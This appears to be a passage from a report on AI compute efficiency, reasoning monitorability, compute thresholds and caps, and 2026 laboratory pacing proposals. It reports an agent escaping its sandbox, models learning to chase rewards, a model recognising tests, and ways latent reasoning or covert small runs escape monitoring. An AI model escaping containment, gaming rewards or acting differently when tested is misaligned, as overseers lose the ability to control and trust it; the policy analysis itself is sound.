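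Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A judge model scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. After the team trained the model to reason more briefly, its average score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained it again, rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the final answer. This recovered 56 percent of the loss in score and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction.

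Stronger pressure to shorten reasoning can make the text unreadable. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a model had to track a series of coin flips. A penalty on length conflicted with writing out the steps the task required, and pushed the model into abbreviations that people could no longer interpret with certainty. Cutting only wasted reasoning is safer. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to mark points where it has an answer or could stop, so that a separate monitor can end the reasoning early. The monitor removed up to half of the wasted tokens, and the same markers helped a safety monitor intervene.

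### Reasoning without words

A more drastic way to save compute is to stop writing the steps down. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. With h for the vector at step t and g for a simple conversion, which may leave the vector unchanged,

next input = g(h_t).

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two systems that do some of their reasoning in vectors instead of words. COCONUT gradually replaces parts of the written reasoning with vectors during training, and CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into them. After a fixed number of vector steps, the model goes back to writing words. Each step still takes a full pass through the network, so these systems save compute only if they use fewer steps than the words they replace.

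Latent reasoning replaces the text that monitors read with vectors. Researchers can try to recover the meaning of these vectors. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) compares them with written reasoning steps, then alters them to test whether the answer changes as predicted. But this work requires the same kind of internal analysis as interpreting any other part of the network, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new model. A laboratory that adopted latent reasoning to save chip time would have to use some of the saved time for that analysis, or give up much of its ability to check how its models reach their answers.

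## Efficiency races and limits on compute

If compute stopped growing, AI laboratories would have to compete mainly by getting more capability from the same chips. This efficiency race could lead to models whose reasoning people can no longer read. It would also change who can build a dangerous model and how well governments can control AI by limiting compute.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

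Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a model of a given capability. Through the performance effect, each developer can train a better model on the same budget. Both follow from one relation:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

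Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with current methods. A leading laboratory can use that much compute, and a follower can use 10²⁴. If everyone's compute stays fixed and everyone's methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower reaches the capability 4.2 years after the leader. By then the leader can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken 10²⁸ with the old methods, so it may have found capabilities that nobody else has.

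Because the largest developers usually encounter new dangers first, Pilz and colleagues want them to test their models and share information about them. Governments can then prepare defences before others catch up. They would have longer to do so during a plateau in compute. If everyone's compute were also growing fivefold a year, the follower would need only 1.7 years to catch up. But the plateau would have to affect everyone. If a cap held the largest runs at 10²⁶ FLOP while the follower's compute kept growing fivefold a year, the follower would match the leader's compute in 2.9 years.

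The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same methods. Governments can track chips because few factories make the best ones and a large cluster draws as much power as a city. Methods are harder to track, since one may fit in a few pages and its owner may never learn that it was copied. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Dario Amodei called in July for tighter controls on chips and on the distillation techniques that help China build powerful open-weight models.

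An efficiency race would probably make laboratories more secretive. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, a method that halves the compute needed is worth a little over three months of progress. If compute is fixed and methods improve 1.5-fold a year, the same method is worth 1.7 years. Laboratories are already careful about what they reveal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that publishing the company's loss figures took some consideration because they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Secrecy slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it also keeps governments from learning how little compute those capabilities now require.

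### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. When lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining (the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model.

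If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ / r^t

after t years. The result depends heavily on r.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 |
| 1.5× | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 |

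The lowest rate is Byrnes's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* for changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018. It excludes the Transformer and any gains from better data and distillation. The highest rate is Ho's best guess for all stages of training. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives a 40-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of intelligence, but cost also depends on chip prices, so the figure does not belong in this formula.

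If most improvements help larger training runs more, a compute threshold erodes more slowly as runs get smaller. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run tenfold, and its gain grows with compute as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. The same method would cut a 10²⁴ FLOP run only about 2.8-fold (10/100^0.28).

While compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including ones that no longer stand out. If compute plateaued, this would largely stop, but capable models would continue to fall below the threshold. A government could lower it every year to keep up, but would then regulate more small companies and universities. It would also need a good estimate of r, which secretive laboratories might not provide.

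Total FLOP also leaves out some of what makes a model strong. Epoch AI notes that the rules often miss compute used for distillation, synthetic data and post-training. Caputo (2025) similarly objects in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to better AI just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, but some frontier models may already fall below it. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. Since June, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

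The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further, suggesting that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A law that counts only the operations in one training run does not cover most of that compute.

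### Would a cap on training runs hold?

A compute cap forbids training runs above a set size, whereas a threshold adds duties for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The coalition would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking their use.

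The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Forethought quotes the proposal's description of this ban as "controversial and normally a bad idea". The case for the ban rests on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years, without anyone breaking the rules.

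Forethought argues that governments would have less need to ban research if better methods helped mainly because runs were growing, since a cap would then slow algorithmic progress too. It halves the rate of progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, so efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. The 10²⁶ FLOP capability would fit under the cap after a hundredfold improvement, or about 6.6 doublings. That would take 3.9 years at 7 months per doubling and 7.2 years at 13.

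That would nearly double the life of the cap, but the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and may not hold for runs a million times larger. A lasting cap would also give researchers more reason to look for methods that work below it. A ban on research would matter more as they did so, and AI agents that run small experiments cheaply would add to the problem.

A ban on dangerous research would be much harder to enforce than a cap on compute. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a ban they would have to judge which ideas were dangerous, and a researcher can work on an idea without telling anyone. The ban might also catch useful work, since building a more interpretable model means experimenting with how models are designed and trained.

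Efficiency also helps developers who cheat on a cap, because smaller runs are easier to hide. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent of that rate, some 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. About 325 chips, or some forty servers, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The world has some 20 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors who overlooked one chip in 60,000 could miss the smaller run.

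McCandlish's disclosure set off an argument about this on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

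Vladimir Nesov replied that the phrase "most Claude models" leaves open the possibility that the strongest ones used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. These are one forum writer's guesses, but the dispute does depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and nobody has published a reliable figure for that.

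### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

The opposite policy would let training runs grow but slow algorithmic progress. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. In the version Forethought describes as AI 2040, training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. That is a millionfold increase, or about 4.6-fold a year, close to the recent pace.

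Forethought considers scale dependence moderate evidence that this would not work. A method whose advantage grows with compute becomes harder to overlook as runs get larger. A badly tuned trial could easily miss a method that saves only a factor of two at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the gain grows as the Transformer's did, the method would save a factor of about 96 at 10³² FLOP (2 × 10^(6 × 0.28)), and even a careless trial would reveal it. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, by 2026 even a poorly built one would beat an LSTM perhaps a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold. Larger runs would also make it worthwhile to try new methods that nobody can test today.

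The 2022 correction to model sizes supports this, since it came fairly soon after the mistake began to matter. The Transformer is a favourable example, though. Most refinements to it since 2017 were close to scale-invariant, so larger runs would not have made them easier to notice, and limits on research might delay such improvements. AI 2040 also aims only to slow algorithmic progress, so its plan could succeed by delaying a major discovery for two years.

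### What happens when a limit ends

Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang. During a pause, companies go on buying chips and finding better methods, and when the pause ends they can use all of these at once. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, methods become three times as efficient each year, and governments halt all frontier training for three years. Afterwards a laboratory could put about 420 times as much effective compute into its next model (2.5³ × 3³). Without a pause, the same growth would have come in steps, with a model at each step for researchers to test and for the public to get used to.

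How much builds up depends on the type of limit. If governments cap only the size of training runs, laboratories keep using better methods in runs of the permitted size, so mainly chips accumulate, about 16-fold over three years in this example. If governments freeze the stock of chips, no extra hardware builds up, and after the freeze ends, compute grows only as fast as factories can supply chips.

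Supporters of pauses reply that, in the example, the jump takes capability no further than it would have gone without the pause, and people have had three more years to prepare. Companies would also probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them, and researchers without large runs would probably find fewer new methods. If the stock of chips and the efficiency of methods each grew only 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be about 11-fold. Governments could also raise a limit gradually. A limit that tripled every six months would spread a 420-fold increase over nearly three years, if every country kept to the schedule.

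The overhang is harder to dismiss because some methods give larger gains at larger scale. Forethought points out that a method giving a 3x gain today could give a 100x gain if discovered later, when runs are larger. After a long cap on compute, laboratories might find several such methods within months. The two-decade delay before neural networks had suitable chips is a loose precedent.

### The 2026 proposals for pacing

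In late 2026 the leading laboratories began to discuss limits on their own models, an early look at how a limit might redirect research. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to measure when to slow down.

He suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, then over N tokens

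loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as models' predictions improve, and he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. He proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI better, for example by finding a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

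Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles, that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that cautious laboratories fall behind without shared rules. They said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its sandbox, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

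Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, illustrate this problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
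|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

OpenAI also found other ways to make progress when pretraining stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. The case is only a partial guide to a hardware plateau, because OpenAI's total compute was growing and nobody had imposed a limit on it. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the earlier stall did not mean that further gains were impossible.

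Kaplan expects that laboratories would deliberately make the same shift under a limit on loss. They would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps even moving some ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit would not count it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Anthropic's point that laboratories could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, which would build up an overhang of methods.

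Kaplan thinks the shift would make models less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. He supports this with misbehaviour scores from automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training together. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better). Four models is a very small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. The tests compared models of different sizes but didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what a limit would change.

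OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing their reasoning down, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan concedes this but replies that developers can also use the better models as monitors. The two companies therefore disagree about which kind of training is more dangerous to expand, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds at equal capability.

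A limit on loss might also be easy to evade. A laboratory could change how it ends pretraining, or add a second training objective, and so raise its loss without hurting the finished product. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would barely affect sales. But Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. He objects instead that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the measure could adjust for this.

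### Limiting research compute

Several of the alternatives would limit research itself. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new model for research. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's second essay on pacing includes a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

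Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that any limit on what models can do lets laboratories keep accumulating better algorithms. If China stole those algorithms, he expects the pacing would probably end immediately. He prefers compute caps that restrict research as well as training.

Such a cap needs a definition of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest one for the compute companies use to improve AI. They want it to hold up even when companies relabel their work, so they would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that helps improve AI. The definition largely excludes safety research and outside customers' use, so companies could move compute there instead of leaving chips idle.

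They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which seems risky given Barnett's data on past innovations. Running at 40 percent of their peak rate, 325 H100s could finish the Transformer's experiments in about five minutes but would need nine days for the Chinchilla study. A cap on research compute would therefore have hindered the Chinchilla discovery far more than the Transformer.
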